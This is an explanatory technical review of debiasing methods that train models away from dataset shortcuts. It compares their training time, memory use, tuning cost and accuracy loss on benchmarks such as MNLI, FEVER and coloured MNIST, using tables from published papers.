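Measured times also include work that the pass count ignores, such as loading images and calculating weights. *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-Sample Gradient* (Ahn, Kim and Yun, 2022) timed several methods on coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which nearly every training image of a given digit has the same colour. The paper's own method trains a bias model first, then measures the size of the loss gradient that each example produces in it. The main model trains on examples drawn in proportion to that size, so it sees examples that contradict the shortcut more often, because they tend to produce large gradients. The comparison also includes Disen, a relative of LfF that mixes features from different examples.

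*Marginal Debiased Network for Fair Visual Recognition* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports timings on BiasedMNIST, where the shortcut is the background colour. It covers LfF and three methods that have no bias model but require every training image to be labelled with its background colour. DI trains a separate classifier for each value of the shortcut. EnD adds a penalty meant to keep information about the shortcut out of the features. MDN, the paper's own method, learns a margin for each combination of label and shortcut, with larger margins for the rare combinations.

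| Task and hardware | Method | Training time | Multiple of standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, small convolutional network, Titan XP (Ahn and colleagues) | Standard training | 14 min 59 s | 1.00 |
| | LfF | 21 min 35 s | 1.44 |
| | Disen | 23 min 18 s | 1.56 |
| | Per-sample gradient | 33 min 31 s | 2.24 |
| BiasedMNIST, small convolutional network, Tesla T4 (Wang and colleagues) | Standard training | about 58 min | 1.00 |
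| | DI | about 59 min | 1.02 |
| | MDN | about 97 min | 1.67 |
| | EnD | about 123 min | 2.12 |
| | LfF | about 149 min | 2.57 |

The per-sample-gradient method takes about as long as two full training runs, as its pass count would suggest. The bias model took 15 min 19 s and the main model 16 min 46 s. Measuring the gradients took another 1 min 26 s. That is only 4.3% of the total, but it was for a single pass over the data, and a training epoch took about nine seconds. The step was slow because Ahn and colleagues could not calculate the gradients of individual examples in batches, even though they restricted it to the network's last layer.

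They also tried measuring the gradients again in every epoch. At 1 min 26 s each, 100 measurements should add about 2 hours 23 minutes. The measured total was 2 hours 54 minutes, more than eleven times as long as standard training. Accuracy on test images without the shortcut was lower, at 92.2% compared with 96.9%. They attribute the drop to unstable training, because the mix of examples changes from epoch to epoch.

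LfF's ratio differs widely between the two papers, although the method trains two equal networks in both. Neither paper explains its figure, so the reasons have to be inferred from the set-ups. Ahn and colleagues' network has only three small convolutional layers, and every image first goes through random cropping, rotation and colour changes. LfF can prepare each batch once and give it to both networks, so only part of the running time doubles. If the network's passes took 44% of the standard run and shared work took the rest, adding a second network would give the measured ratio of 1.44.

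Wang and colleagues' network uses larger filters, 7 by 7 pixels instead of 4 by 4, so its passes probably take up more of the running time, which would move the ratio closer to 2. A ratio above 2 means LfF must involve work that standard training doesn't, perhaps calculating a weight for every example or evaluating two models instead of one. Differences in code and hardware could also affect the ratio. A ratio measured on one small network therefore doesn't reliably predict the ratio on another.

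EnD took more than twice as long as standard training, even though it has no second network. DI took only about a minute longer than standard training, but it needs a shortcut label for every image, and people have to add those labels if the dataset doesn't include them.

The networks in the table are tiny. In larger models, the passes usually take up most of the running time, so the pass count should be a better guide. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports that one epoch on Waterbirds took 6.6 seconds with the much larger ResNet50 on an A100 GPU. At that speed, a main model would need about 33 minutes for 300 epochs, and a bias model that trains for a tenth as long would add a little over three minutes.

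If the main model grows while the bias model stays the same size, r shrinks and so does the overhead. TinyBERT would add proportionally less compute to training a model with billions of parameters than it adds to training BERT-base, though a bias model's size also affects the main model's accuracy.

### Memory

Joint training keeps two models in memory. On BiasedMNIST, LfF doubled the number of parameters from 0.53 million to 1.06 million, but GPU memory rose only 14%, from 1,439 to 1,641 MiB, because the parameters of such a small network take up very little memory. Wang and colleagues trained with Adam, which requires storing four numbers per parameter: its value, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes each, these take up about 8 MB for the standard model. Images, intermediate results and the software itself use the rest of the memory. MDN used almost as much memory as LfF,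 1,639 MiB, but added almost no parameters.

Parameter memory matters more in larger models. By the same arithmetic, BERT-base needs about 1.8 GB for its parameters, gradients and running averages, and a second BERT-base trained jointly needs another 1.8 GB. A frozen copy needs only about 0.4 GB for its parameters, and it doesn't have to keep intermediate results for a backward pass. If the bias model's predictions are cached, the model doesn't have to be in memory at all. For MNLI, the cache holds three label probabilities per training example and takes up less than 5 MB.

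Some methods also store a history for each example. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' method, TAB, records the bias model's loss on every example in every epoch. The storage is trivial for 48,000 images and 100 epochs (4.8 million numbers), but they note that it grows with the number of examples times the number of epochs and could become a burden for massive datasets.

### Slower convergence

The pass count holds only if the main model needs as many epochs as it would under standard training, and He et al. found that it needed more. They trained BERT for four epochs in the standard way but for eight with their version of product of experts, because the debiased models converged slowly. They trained their two other main models, which are older and smaller than BERT, for 80 epochs instead of 30.

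The longer training schedule can take more compute than the bias model. With one of the single-layer bias models, the longer schedule alone raises the compute for debiased BERT to about twice that of standard training, and for the smaller models to about 2.7 times. If the bias model is instead a BERT trained for four epochs, the total for debiased BERT could reach 3.1 times the compute of standard training, or somewhat less because the bias model reads only the hypotheses.

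Slow convergence is expected with this loss because an example that the bias model solves confidently gives the main model almost no gradient, yet its two passes take as much compute as any other example's. He et al. describe this as a reduction in the effective size of the training data, and a smaller effective dataset needs more epochs to provide the same training signal.

Not everyone lengthens training. Sanh and colleagues say they follow the standard setup for BERT, and Ahn and colleagues list 100 epochs for every method on coloured MNIST. Whether a method doubles the epochs therefore has to be checked in each case.

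A debiased model could also improve simply because it trained for longer. Lee and colleagues' method adds 5,000 training steps to LfF's 50,000, so they also ran ordinary LfF for 55,000 steps as a control. The additional steps explained little of the improvement. On coloured MNIST, accuracy was 76.8% for the original LfF, 77.0% for the longer run and 81.2% for their method. On a set of face photographs, the figures were 69.2%, 70.7% and 75.1%, respectively.

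### Tuning and repeated runs

A debiasing method usually has its own settings, and each combination that researchers try requires another training run. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured how much compute this adds, and designed TAB to have no settings beyond those of standard training. TAB trains a bias model, splits each class into two clusters by how each example's loss changed during that training, and repeats examples from the smaller cluster until both are the same size. It then trains the main model from scratch on the enlarged dataset.

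Based on the pass count, a single run of TAB could require nearly three times the compute of standard training if its two models train for the same number of epochs, because the enlarged dataset can be almost twice the size of the original. On coloured MNIST, the slowest run took about 2.5 times as long as standard training.

Searching over JTT's settings, with five values for the number of epochs in the first stage and five for λ (25 combinations), took 14.8 times as long as one run of TAB. MaskTune trains a model, hides the parts of each image that the model relied on and trains it for one more epoch. Searching over its settings took only 1.14 times as long as TAB.

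The figure of 14.8 compares one TAB run with an entire JTT search. If the TAB run took 2.5 times as long as standard training, the JTT search took as long as 37 standard runs, or about 1.5 for each combination of settings. An average JTT run was therefore probably faster than a TAB run, and TAB's advantage comes from needing only one run. Anyone who already knows good settings for JTT can avoid most of the search time.

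However, settings that work well on one dataset don't reliably work well on others. The best value of q for LfF was 0.1 on one version of coloured MNIST, 0.75 on another version and on Waterbirds, and 0.95 on a set of action photographs. TAB also needs tuning. Like JTT, LfF and MaskTune in this comparison, it takes its learning rate and weight decay from a search using standard training, which took 24 runs for a typical dataset of real photographs.

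Searches become harder to complete as datasets grow. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used only 15% of the training images in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, so that they could finish the search for every method. On a bird dataset with 200 classes, they cut the JTT search to six combinations because training took too long. Their experiments took 450 to 500 GPU hours in total.

A search can also choose the wrong model despite all that compute. Without labels for the shortcut, researchers can only select settings by average accuracy on validation data. These data usually contain the same shortcut, so they favour a model that follows it. In the search over LfF's settings, this procedure chose q = 0.05, the smallest value available, on nearly every dataset. As q approaches zero, the bias model's loss becomes the standard loss, which does not favour easy examples.

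On Waterbirds, the JTT model selected by average accuracy had a worst-group accuracy of 44.5%, slightly below the 44.9% of standard training. The best of the 25 combinations had a worst-group accuracy about 1.36 times that of the selected model, but it could not be identified from average accuracy. Getting the full benefit of the search requires labeling the shortcut in at least a validation set.

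Random variation between runs increases the number of runs needed, especially on tests that show whether debiasing worked. Sanh and colleagues averaged their results over six runs with different seeds. For product of experts, accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS had a standard deviation of 5.9 points, compared with 0.4 on MNLI. A common rule of thumb is that a difference between two methods should be at least twice its standard error. By that rule, confirming a one-point difference on MNLI takes two runs of each method, while confirming a five-point difference on HANS takes about twelve.

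### Several bias models and the work of finding shortcuts

If a dataset has several known shortcuts and each needs its own bias model, the compute for training and running bias models grows with the number of shortcuts. With two full-size bias models and cached predictions, training takes slightly more than three times the compute of standard training in total. Two bias models the size of TinyBERT add less than 8%. One bias model can also cover several shortcuts. TinyBERT learned both the negation and the word-overlap shortcuts in MNLI, and one of He and colleagues' small classifiers receives features for both.

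Lee and colleagues use several bias models for a single shortcut. They found that networks with different random starting values relied on different visible signs of gender in face photographs, such as lips or hairstyle. Their method briefly trains five bias models and uses their votes to decide which examples contradict the shortcut. It then leaves those examples out when training LfF's bias model, so that this model relies more heavily on the shortcut.

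Each of the five models trains for 1,000 steps, adding 5,000 steps in total. That is 10% more steps than LfF alone but about 5% more passes, because each added step trains one network while an LfF step trains two. The five models use the same memory in turn, so the number of parameters held in memory during training doesn't increase. With the larger network tested, the method needed up to 4.3 GB on a V100 GPU.

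Bias models that target a known shortcut also require someone to find that shortcut first. Sanh and colleagues call this process costly, time-consuming and error-prone, and note that it may require private details of how annotators produced the data, but they don't estimate the hours involved. Using TinyBERT replaces much of that labour with a little compute, though they still sorted its errors by hand to learn which shortcuts it had picked up.

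### No extra cost after training

Once the bias model is discarded, each prediction takes the same time and memory as it would after standard training, because the main model's architecture is the same. An ensemble, by contrast, combines the predictions of several models each time. Lee and colleagues tested an ensemble of debiased models and note that it needs much more computation and memory for each prediction.

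How much the training overhead matters depends partly on how heavily people will use the model. Training a full-size bias model on MNLI for four epochs and caching its predictions takes as much compute as about 5.1 million forward passes of the main model. A service that handles a million requests a day would use that much compute in less than a week. For a research model that makes a few hundred thousand test predictions and then goes out of use, training accounts for nearly all the compute.

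## How much in-distribution accuracy is lost, and why

Accuracy loss on the original benchmark varies widely, even with a single method and dataset. When He and colleagues trained models on MNLI with their version of product of experts, BERT lost as little as 0.2 points and an older model lost as much as 15.9.

Clark et al. and He et al. give the same two explanations for the loss of in-distribution accuracy. The shortcut produces right answers on the benchmark, so a model that stops using it loses some of them. Down-weighting training examples also reduces the effective size of the training data.

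A model that ignores a shortcut unavoidably loses some accuracy, but only on data where the shortcut works. Debiased training can also leave a model knowing too little about the task, which lowers its accuracy on other data as well. This second loss is avoidable, at least in principle, because the down-weighted examples still contain evidence about the task that a better method could use.

### A toy case

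Suppose a task has two equally common labels, and each input contains a shortcut that points to the right label 90% of the time and a genuine cue that does so 85% of the time, with independent errors. A model that follows the shortcut scores 90% in distribution and 50% on data where the shortcut is random. A model that follows the genuine cue scores 85% on both. Switching to the genuine cue therefore lowers benchmark accuracy by five points and raises accuracy by 35 points where the shortcut is random.

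Combining the cues is no more accurate than following the shortcut alone. The choice between them matters only when they disagree, which happens on 22% of examples. The shortcut is right on 13.5% of all examples (0.9 × 0.15) and the genuine cue on 8.5% (0.1 × 0.85), so the most accurate rule always follows the shortcut and scores 90%. Without the shortcut, the highest possible score is 85%, so a loss of five points is unavoidable.

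If the genuine cue were right 95% of the time, the best rule would follow it on every example, and ignoring the shortcut would not reduce accuracy. In real data, the strength of the genuine evidence varies, so the shortcut can still change the best prediction on examples where the model can't classify confidently from the rest of the input. A model that uses the rest of the input well should have fewer such examples and lose less accuracy.

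All this assumes that the main model learns the genuine cue perfectly. If down-weighting leaves it with too little data and it reaches only 80% accuracy, it loses ten points on the benchmark, five of which are avoidable. On data where the shortcut is random, its accuracy is also five points lower than it could be.

A common estimate of how much data a weighted dataset is worth, as a fraction of its n examples, is

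(Σw)² / (n × Σw²)

where w is the weight of each example. With an accurate bias model, example reweighting gives a weight of 0.1 to the 90% of examples that the shortcut solves and 0.9 to the rest. The formula then gives 0.0324 / 0.09, or 36%. Debiased focal loss with γ = 2 squares the weights and lowers the figure to 12%, while deleting every example that the shortcut solves leaves 10%. For a dataset the size of MNLI, 36% is still about 141,000 examples. Whether the reduction lowers accuracy depends on how much data the model needs to learn the genuine cue.

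### Measuring both losses on synthetic data

Splitting a measured loss in this way requires knowing how the same model would score if it had trained on the same data without the shortcut. Researchers cannot remove word overlap from MNLI without also changing the sentences in other ways, but they can easily randomise a shortcut they added themselves.

Clark and colleagues did this with "Indicator", another of their datasets with added digits. The digit at the start of each MNLI hypothesis indicated the true label 80% of the time, and the bias model received only that digit as input. They tested each main model on examples with the same kind of digit and on examples with random ones. For comparison, they also trained the main model, a recurrent network older than BERT, on data with random digits.

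| Training | Accuracy with the shortcut present | Accuracy with the shortcut random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 86.49% | 69.36% | 17.13 |
| Reweighting | 82.74% | 75.44% | 7.30 |
| Product of experts | 81.32% | 76.27% | 5.05 |
| Learned-mixin | 81.35% | 76.29% | 5.06 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 77.65% | 76.77% | 0.88 |
| Standard training without the shortcut | 78.94% | 78.94% | 0 |

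Learned-mixin with the entropy penalty scores 8.8 points lower than standard training when the shortcut is present. About 7.6 of those points come from the shortcut itself, judging by the model trained without it, and the remaining 1.3 are an avoidable loss.

The 1.3-point gap slightly understates what the main model failed to learn, because the model still gets a little help from the digit. When the digits are random, any remaining reliance on them hurts accuracy, and the model scores 2.2 points below the one trained without the shortcut. The shortfall in learning is probably between these two figures, since that is where a version that ignored the digit completely would likely score.

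Product of experts loses only 5.2 points in distribution, but it leaves more of the shortcut in place, so its accuracy still falls by about five points when the digit becomes random. Going from product of experts to learned-mixin with the penalty lowers in-distribution accuracy by another 3.7 points and raises accuracy on random digits by only 0.5. A small loss on the benchmark can therefore mean that a method has removed little of the shortcut.

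The split is similar in the other two synthetic datasets. When the digit usually ruled out one label, the shortcut contributed 4.6 points and the remainder was 0.4. In the "Dependent" data, where a second digit marked the examples on which the bias model was unreliable, the shortcut contributed 9.0 points and the remainder was 2.2.

These experiments are favourable to debiasing, because the bias model had no access to the sentences and so could not learn anything useful from them. He and colleagues ran a more realistic test on SNLI. They put a label and the word "and" in front of each hypothesis. The label was correct in a chosen share of the training examples and random in the rest. Their bias model read the whole hypothesis, since in practice researchers may suspect that the hypothesis contains a shortcut without knowing what it is.

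When added labels revealed the correct answer in 90% of the training examples, standard models lost about 20 points of accuracy compared with training on data without those labels. The debiased models lost at most about five points, but they were less accurate than standard models when the data had no added labels.

To find out why, He and colleagues considered the ideal case, in which the bias model recognises exactly the examples that give away the answer and product of experts amounts to deleting them. This beat both standard training and debiasing with the hypothesis-only model. They attribute the advantage over the hypothesis-only model to that model having learned useful features of the hypothesis along with the shortcut, which kept the main model from fully learning those features.

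Even the ideal method lost accuracy when most training examples contained a shortcut to the answer. If 90% of SNLI's 549,367 training pairs contain one, the method has only about 55,000 to learn from. The drop in accuracy comes from this shortage of informative examples, so more data without the shortcut would remove it, but a different loss function would not.

### Losses on real benchmarks

The table below gives accuracy on each original benchmark, or F1 for SQuAD. He et al. trained three main models: DA, which compares the words of the two sentences without using their order; ESIM, which reads the sentences in order with a recurrent network; and BERT. Their ranges cover three bias models: a hypothesis-only BERT, a bag-of-words classifier (which ignores word order), and the same classifier with hand-made features added. BiDAF is a reading-comprehension model that predates BERT.

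| Source | Benchmark and main model | Standard training | Product of experts | Another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | MNLI, BERT | 84.5 | 81.7 to 84.3 | Deletion: 51.7 to 65.5 |
| He and colleagues | MNLI, ESIM | 78.1 | 68.8 to 75.0 | Deletion: 27.1 to 63.0 |
| He and colleagues | MNLI, DA | 72.2 | 56.3 to 68.6 | Deletion: 26.8 to 57.5 |
| Clark and colleagues | MNLI, BERT | 84.2 | 83.0 | Learned-mixin with penalty: 84.0 |
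| Clark and colleagues | SQuAD, BiDAF | 80.6 | 78.6 | Learned-mixin with penalty: 75.9 |
| Utama and colleagues | MNLI, BERT, hypothesis-only bias model | 84.3 | 83.5 | Learned-mixin with penalty: 80.5 |
| Utama and colleagues | FEVER, BERT | 85.8 | 83.3 | Learned-mixin with penalty: 83.1 |
| Utama and colleagues | QQP paraphrases, BERT | 88.4 | 80.8 | Learned-mixin with penalty: 77.5 |
| Utama and colleagues | QQP non-paraphrases, BERT | 92.5 | 93.5 | Learned-mixin with penalty: 91.9 |
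| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | FEVER, BERT | 86.0 | 86.5 | Debiased focal loss: 83.1 |
| Sanh and colleagues | MNLI, BERT | 84.5 | 81.4 | Product of experts plus standard loss: 83.3 |
| Sanh and colleagues | FEVER, BERT | 85.6 | 82.0 | Product of experts plus standard loss: 85.3 |

In these experiments, BERT loses at most 3.6 points with product of experts on MNLI and FEVER, while the weaker main models lose much more. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found the same pattern on SNLI with a hypothesis-only bias model. With product of experts, BERT lost 0.4 points and InferSent, an older sentence encoder, lost 3.9. With debiased focal loss, BERT lost 1.0 points and InferSent lost 10.7.

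InferSent's lost accuracy came entirely from easy examples. Under debiased focal loss, its accuracy on the full SNLI test set fell from 84.2% to 73.5%, but its accuracy on the hard subset rose from 68.9% to 73.1%. After debiasing, InferSent did about equally well on easy and hard examples.

DA's largest loss has a different cause. DA compares only individual words, so He and colleagues describe it as essentially a bag-of-words model. A bag-of-words bias model therefore captures nearly everything DA could learn, including much real information about meaning, and product of experts leaves DA little to learn from.

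A second test supports this explanation. It adds the phrase "true is true" to ordinary MNLI examples, which lowers the share of overlapping words. Debiased DA's F1 score fell for all three labels, from 46.7 to 35.2 for entailment, from 60.5 to 41.7 for contradiction and from 57.8 to 43.8 for neutral. With the same bias model, BERT lost between 0.9 and 3.3 points. If debiased DA had only stopped using shortcuts, it should have kept most of its ability on this test.

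Debiasing can lower accuracy on one label while raising it on the other, which an average over both labels would hide. On QQP, product of experts lowered BERT's accuracy on paraphrases by 7.6 points and raised it on non-paraphrases by 1.0. Shared words suggest a paraphrase, so a model that relies on them less will miss some paraphrases it used to recognise. The changes were larger on PAWS, where all pairs share most of their words. Accuracy fell from 96.9% to 71.0% on paraphrases and rose from 9.8% to 49.9% on non-paraphrases.

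Utama and colleagues also got different results depending on the shortcut they targeted. Learned-mixin lowered MNLI accuracy by 3.8 points when they used it against the hypothesis-only shortcut, but by almost nothing against word overlap. It also helped less against word overlap, raising average HANS accuracy only from 61.1% to 64.9%. Product of experts, used against word overlap, lowered accuracy on the MNLI test set by 1.6 points.

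### Conflicting results on FEVER

Published papers disagree about one figure in the table, the accuracy of product of experts on FEVER. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report 86.46%, compared with 85.99% for standard training. Sanh and colleagues reprint the figure as 84.46%, which would turn a small gain into a loss of 1.5 points. This is almost certainly a copying error, since the other three figures they take from the same table match the original, and Utama and colleagues, in their paper on unknown biases, give 86.5%. Product of experts therefore lost no accuracy in this experiment.

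The other two experiments in the table did find a loss on FEVER with product of experts. If lost accuracy were simply the price of removing the shortcut, the largest gain in robustness should come with the largest loss. The results do not follow that pattern:

| Source | Change on FEVER | Change on FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | +0.5 | +9.8 |
| Utama and colleagues | −2.5 | +3.8 |
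| Sanh and colleagues | −3.6 | +4.8 |

The bias models may account for part of the difference. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained a claim-only model together with the main model, while Utama and colleagues trained one beforehand. Sanh and colleagues used TinyBERT, which also takes the evidence as input, so it can learn part of the real task. But Utama and colleagues later used a bias model that also took the evidence as input, and BERT lost only 0.2 points on FEVER. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues don't report how much their FEVER results varied between runs, so some of the 9.8-point gain could be luck.

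### Deletion as a baseline

Deleting the examples that the bias model solves is the simplest alternative to down-weighting, but it loses far more accuracy. BERT's accuracy on MNLI falls by between 19.0 and 32.8 points.

A shortage of data cannot fully explain the lost accuracy. The hypothesis-only bias model is right on 52.5% of the MNLI development set, and the one with hand-made features on 65.4%. If they do about as well on the training set, deleting the examples they get right leaves about 187,000 and 136,000 pairs respectively, which are still large datasets. But deletion also reverses the shortcut, as BERT's results on HANS showed. In the toy case, a main model that learned the reversed shortcut would be right only 10% of the time on the original benchmark.

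Something similar happened to the weaker models in He and colleagues' experiments. After deletion with the bag-of-words bias model, DA and ESIM scored 26.8% and 27.1% on MNLI, where always guessing the most common label gives 35.4%. On SNLI they scored 27.1% and 22.2%, compared with 34.2% for guessing. Learning too little would only lower a model's accuracy towards the guessing rate, so models that score well below it must have learned something systematically wrong for the benchmark.

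Deletion worked well in the ideal SNLI experiment because the labels added to the remaining examples were random, so the main model had no reverse shortcut to learn. Ordinary bias models do not separate the examples as cleanly.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

The evidence from real data makes it possible to test a common argument for why debiasing must lower benchmark accuracy. In full, it goes as follows:

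1. The benchmark's test set contains the shortcut, and its relation to the label is the same as in the training data.
2. The shortcut gives the right answer on some examples that the model would otherwise get wrong.
3. Standard training makes the best possible use of the whole input, including the shortcut.
4. Debiased training stops the main model from using the shortcut.
5. Therefore, the debiased model is less accurate on the benchmark.

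The claim about the test set is true almost by definition. On MNLI, the hypothesis-only bias model beats guessing by 17 points on unseen examples.

How often the shortcut corrects an answer that would otherwise be wrong depends on the main model. On MNLI, product of experts with the hypothesis-only bias model lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for DA, 3.1 for ESIM and 0.2 for BERT. This pattern would be expected if BERT could usually predict the label from the two sentences and seldom needed the shortcut, but BERT may also have kept more of the shortcut than the other models.

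The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that standard training makes the best use of the input. Once the shortcut solves an example, the gradient from that example is close to zero, so the model learns little from the genuine evidence in it, even though that evidence could have helped on other examples. Debiased training can therefore raise benchmark accuracy if the model gains more from learning the task better than it loses by relying less on the shortcut.

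The same debiasing method can raise in-distribution accuracy on one dataset and lower it on another. In their paper on unknown biases, Utama and colleagues trained a bias model on a small random part of each dataset and used its predictions to reweight the rest. On FEVER, in-distribution accuracy rose from 85.6% to 87.2%, and accuracy on the symmetric test rose by 2.5 points. On MNLI, in-distribution accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.4%.

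Clark and colleagues also tested debiasing on TriviaQA, a reading-comprehension dataset. They removed all questions about locations from the training data, so a model could learn that the answer is never a place. The only input to their bias model was whether each word belonged to the name of a person, a place or something else. Product of experts raised the share of exactly correct answers from 41.2% to 44.4% on the location questions, and from 59.3% to 60.0% on the kinds of question used in training. Learned-mixin with the penalty reached 47.8% on the location questions but lost 1.5 points on the others.

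Debiased training also does not always stop the main model from using the shortcut. On the Indicator data, a model trained with product of experts still partly relied on it. On SQuAD, learned-mixin without the entropy penalty lost only 0.2 points of F1 because it barely changed the model's behavior. It was no more robust than standard training, scoring 42.3 against 42.5 on the adversarial test.

The best possible model that ignores the shortcut cannot have higher in-distribution accuracy than the best possible model that can use it, because the second model could also ignore the shortcut. This limits the accuracy that debiasing can achieve in distribution, but real models are usually some way below that limit. Debiasing therefore might not reduce a particular model's accuracy, and if it does, the loss might be avoidable.

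### Signs of avoidable loss on real data

Utama and colleagues trained a BERT model on MNLI with product of experts, using a word-overlap bias model, and found that most of the lost accuracy came from examples that the bias model classifies correctly. When they combined the two models' predictions at test time, MNLI accuracy returned to the level of standard training, but the failure on HANS also returned.

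The toy case gives the same result. If the main model follows the genuine cue and the bias model follows the shortcut, their product follows the shortcut whenever they disagree, because the bias model is more confident. The combination scores 90% in distribution and 50% on random data, the same as a model that uses only the shortcut.

This experiment shows which examples account for the loss, but not how much of the loss was avoidable. The bias model answers these examples correctly, so adding it back restores the accuracy whether the main model has only stopped using the shortcut or has also failed to learn the genuine evidence in them.

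If two methods are equally robust and one loses less accuracy, the other's extra loss was not needed for that robustness. On FEVER, Utama and colleagues compared product of experts with the reweighting method of Schuster and colleagues, which bases its weights on how strongly short phrases in the claims are associated with each label. Both methods raised accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 57.9% to 61.7%. Reweighting lowered accuracy on FEVER itself by 0.3 points and product of experts lowered it by 2.5, so about 2.2 points of the latter's loss brought no additional robustness on this test.

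Clark and colleagues made a similar comparison on SQuAD with two bias models. Both pick out sentences that share distinctive words with the question, but one leaves out pronouns and numbers. With the bias model that uses all words, learned-mixin with the penalty lost 6.5 points of F1 on SQuAD and gained 5.8 on the adversarial test. With the other, it lost 4.7 and gained 9.3. Clark and colleagues left out pronouns and numbers because they knew that the misleading sentences in the adversarial test never repeat those from the question, which helps explain the larger gain. The smaller loss suggests that the bias model that uses all words had also made BiDAF rely less on helpful information.

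Sanh and colleagues added the standard training loss, with a weight of 0.3, to the product-of-experts loss, so that the main model gets some training signal even from examples that the bias model solves. On SQuAD, product of experts alone had lowered BERT's F1 from 88.7 to 83.1. The added loss brought it back to 86.5 and raised the adversarial score from 54.9 to 56.8. At least part of the drop in F1 was therefore avoidable, and Sanh and colleagues suggest that their bias model had picked up useful information on this dataset.

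On MNLI, the same added loss term recovered 2.0 of the 3.2 points of accuracy that product of experts had lost, but accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS fell from 56.4% to 41.4%. Much of the recovered accuracy probably came from the model using word overlap again. On FEVER, the added term recovered 3.3 of the 3.6 points but lost 2.1 of the 4.8 points gained on the symmetric test.

Reducing the down-weighting during training gave similarly mixed results on MNLI. Utama and colleagues did this with the method from their paper on unknown biases. With product of experts, MNLI accuracy rose from 80.7% to 81.9%, but HANS accuracy fell from 68.5% to 66.8%. With reweighting, accuracy rose on both, from 81.4% to 82.3% on MNLI and from 68.6% to 69.7% on HANS. HANS results vary so much between runs that the small gain on HANS may be chance, but there is no sign that recovering accuracy on MNLI made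 the reweighted model less robust.

The clearest sign of avoidable loss is lower accuracy on a test where the targeted shortcut does not help. Sanh and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI with TinyBERT as the bias model and tested it on the hard subset, where hypothesis shortcuts do not help. A model that had only stopped using those shortcuts should do at least as well there as one trained normally. Product of experts instead lowered accuracy from 81.2% with standard training to 78.1%. When they added the standard loss, at a weight they chose using development data, accuracy rose to 82.0%.

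## What makes the accuracy loss larger or smaller

Debiased training lowers benchmark accuracy more when it reduces the weight of more training examples or reduces each one's weight further. It affects more examples when the bias model is stronger or the shortcut is more widespread, and it reduces each example's weight further when the bias model is overconfident or the loss function is steeper.

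### The strength of the bias model

He et al. trained the same three main models on SNLI against three bias models that differed in accuracy. The more accurate the bias model, the more accuracy each main model lost.

| Bias model | Its own accuracy on SNLI | Points lost by BERT | Points lost by ESIM | Points lost by DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only BERT | 61.8% | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Hand-made features | 76.7% | 4.3 | 8.8 | 10.3 |
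| Bag of words | 81.2% | 6.1 | 25.7 | 22.7 |

DA reaches 85.3% accuracy with standard training. The bag-of-words bias model comes within about four points of that, so it leaves DA little to learn, as on MNLI.

These bias models also take different inputs, so their accuracy may not be the only cause. Sanh and colleagues varied only the size of the bias model. They trained BERT on MNLI with product of experts, using as bias models smaller versions of BERT that had 4.4 million to 41.4 million parameters and took both sentences as input. As the bias model grew, accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS rose up to a point, while accuracy on MNLI fell slightly at first and then steeply.

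| Training | MNLI | HANS, non-entailed | HANS, entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 26.7% | 98.1% |
| Product of experts, 4.4 million parameters (TinyBERT) | 81.4% | 56.4% | 81.1% |
| Product of experts, 41.4 million parameters | 28% | 97% | 3% |

The main model scored 97% because it labeled almost every HANS example "not entailed". Its overall HANS accuracy was 50%, the same as always answering "entailment" would give. On MNLI, its accuracy was below the 35.4% it would get by always guessing the most common label. As with deletion, the main model seems to have learned the shortcut in reverse.

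Sanh and colleagues attribute the collapse to a shortage of examples that the main model can learn from. The main model learns most from the bias model's confident errors, and TinyBERT, which is 67% accurate on the MNLI development set, makes many of them. A larger bias model classifies more examples correctly and with more confidence, so the main model gets almost no gradient from most of the dataset and most of its signal from a shrinking set of errors. That set is probably even smaller than development accuracy suggests, because the bias model makes its predictions on the same examples it trained on.

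The remaining examples are also less typical of the task. Many contradict a shortcut, and some are mislabelled. Sanh and colleagues placed TinyBERT's confident errors on a "data map", which sorts examples by how confidently and how consistently a model predicts the true label during training. The errors fell mostly in the hard-to-learn region, where earlier work had found a significant proportion of wrong labels. If 3% of a dataset's labels are wrong and the bias model's predictions match none of them, those examples make up 9% of the model's errors when it is 67% accurate, but 30% when it is 90% accurate.

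A larger bias model does not always cause a larger accuracy loss. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, trained each bias model only on examples that contain a particular cue. The table gives their results for MNLI examples where the cue is that every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. The last column covers development examples that have this cue but are not entailed.

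| Bias model | MNLI | Counterexamples to the cue |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 83.8% | 28.6% |
| Logistic regression | 83.5% | 38.9% |
| BERT-tiny | 80.0% | 45.3% |
| BERT-mini | 80.7% | 43.0% |
| BERT-small | 82.0% | 40.7% |
| BERT-medium | 82.0% | 36.8% |
| BERT-base | 82.7% | 37.8% |

Here the smallest BERT caused the largest loss. This result probably differs from Sanh and colleagues' because these bias models were trained on only a narrow set of examples, most of them entailed, so extra capacity did little to help them learn the rest of the task.

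The best size for the bias model also depended on the cue. When the cue was negation words in the hypothesis, logistic regression gave the highest accuracy on counterexamples, though it was barely better than standard training (77.7% against 77.2%). With BERT-base as the bias model, accuracy on those examples fell to 60.8%.

### The share of examples that the shortcut solves

Even a simple bias model can answer most of a dataset correctly if the shortcut is common enough. Utama and colleagues found that word overlap alone gives the right answer for almost 80% of the training examples in QQP. On 53% of them, their bias model gave the right answer a probability above 0.8. The same kind of bias model did so on only 12% of MNLI. Part of the gap may arise because QQP has two labels and MNLI has three, which makes 0.8 easier to reach on QQP.

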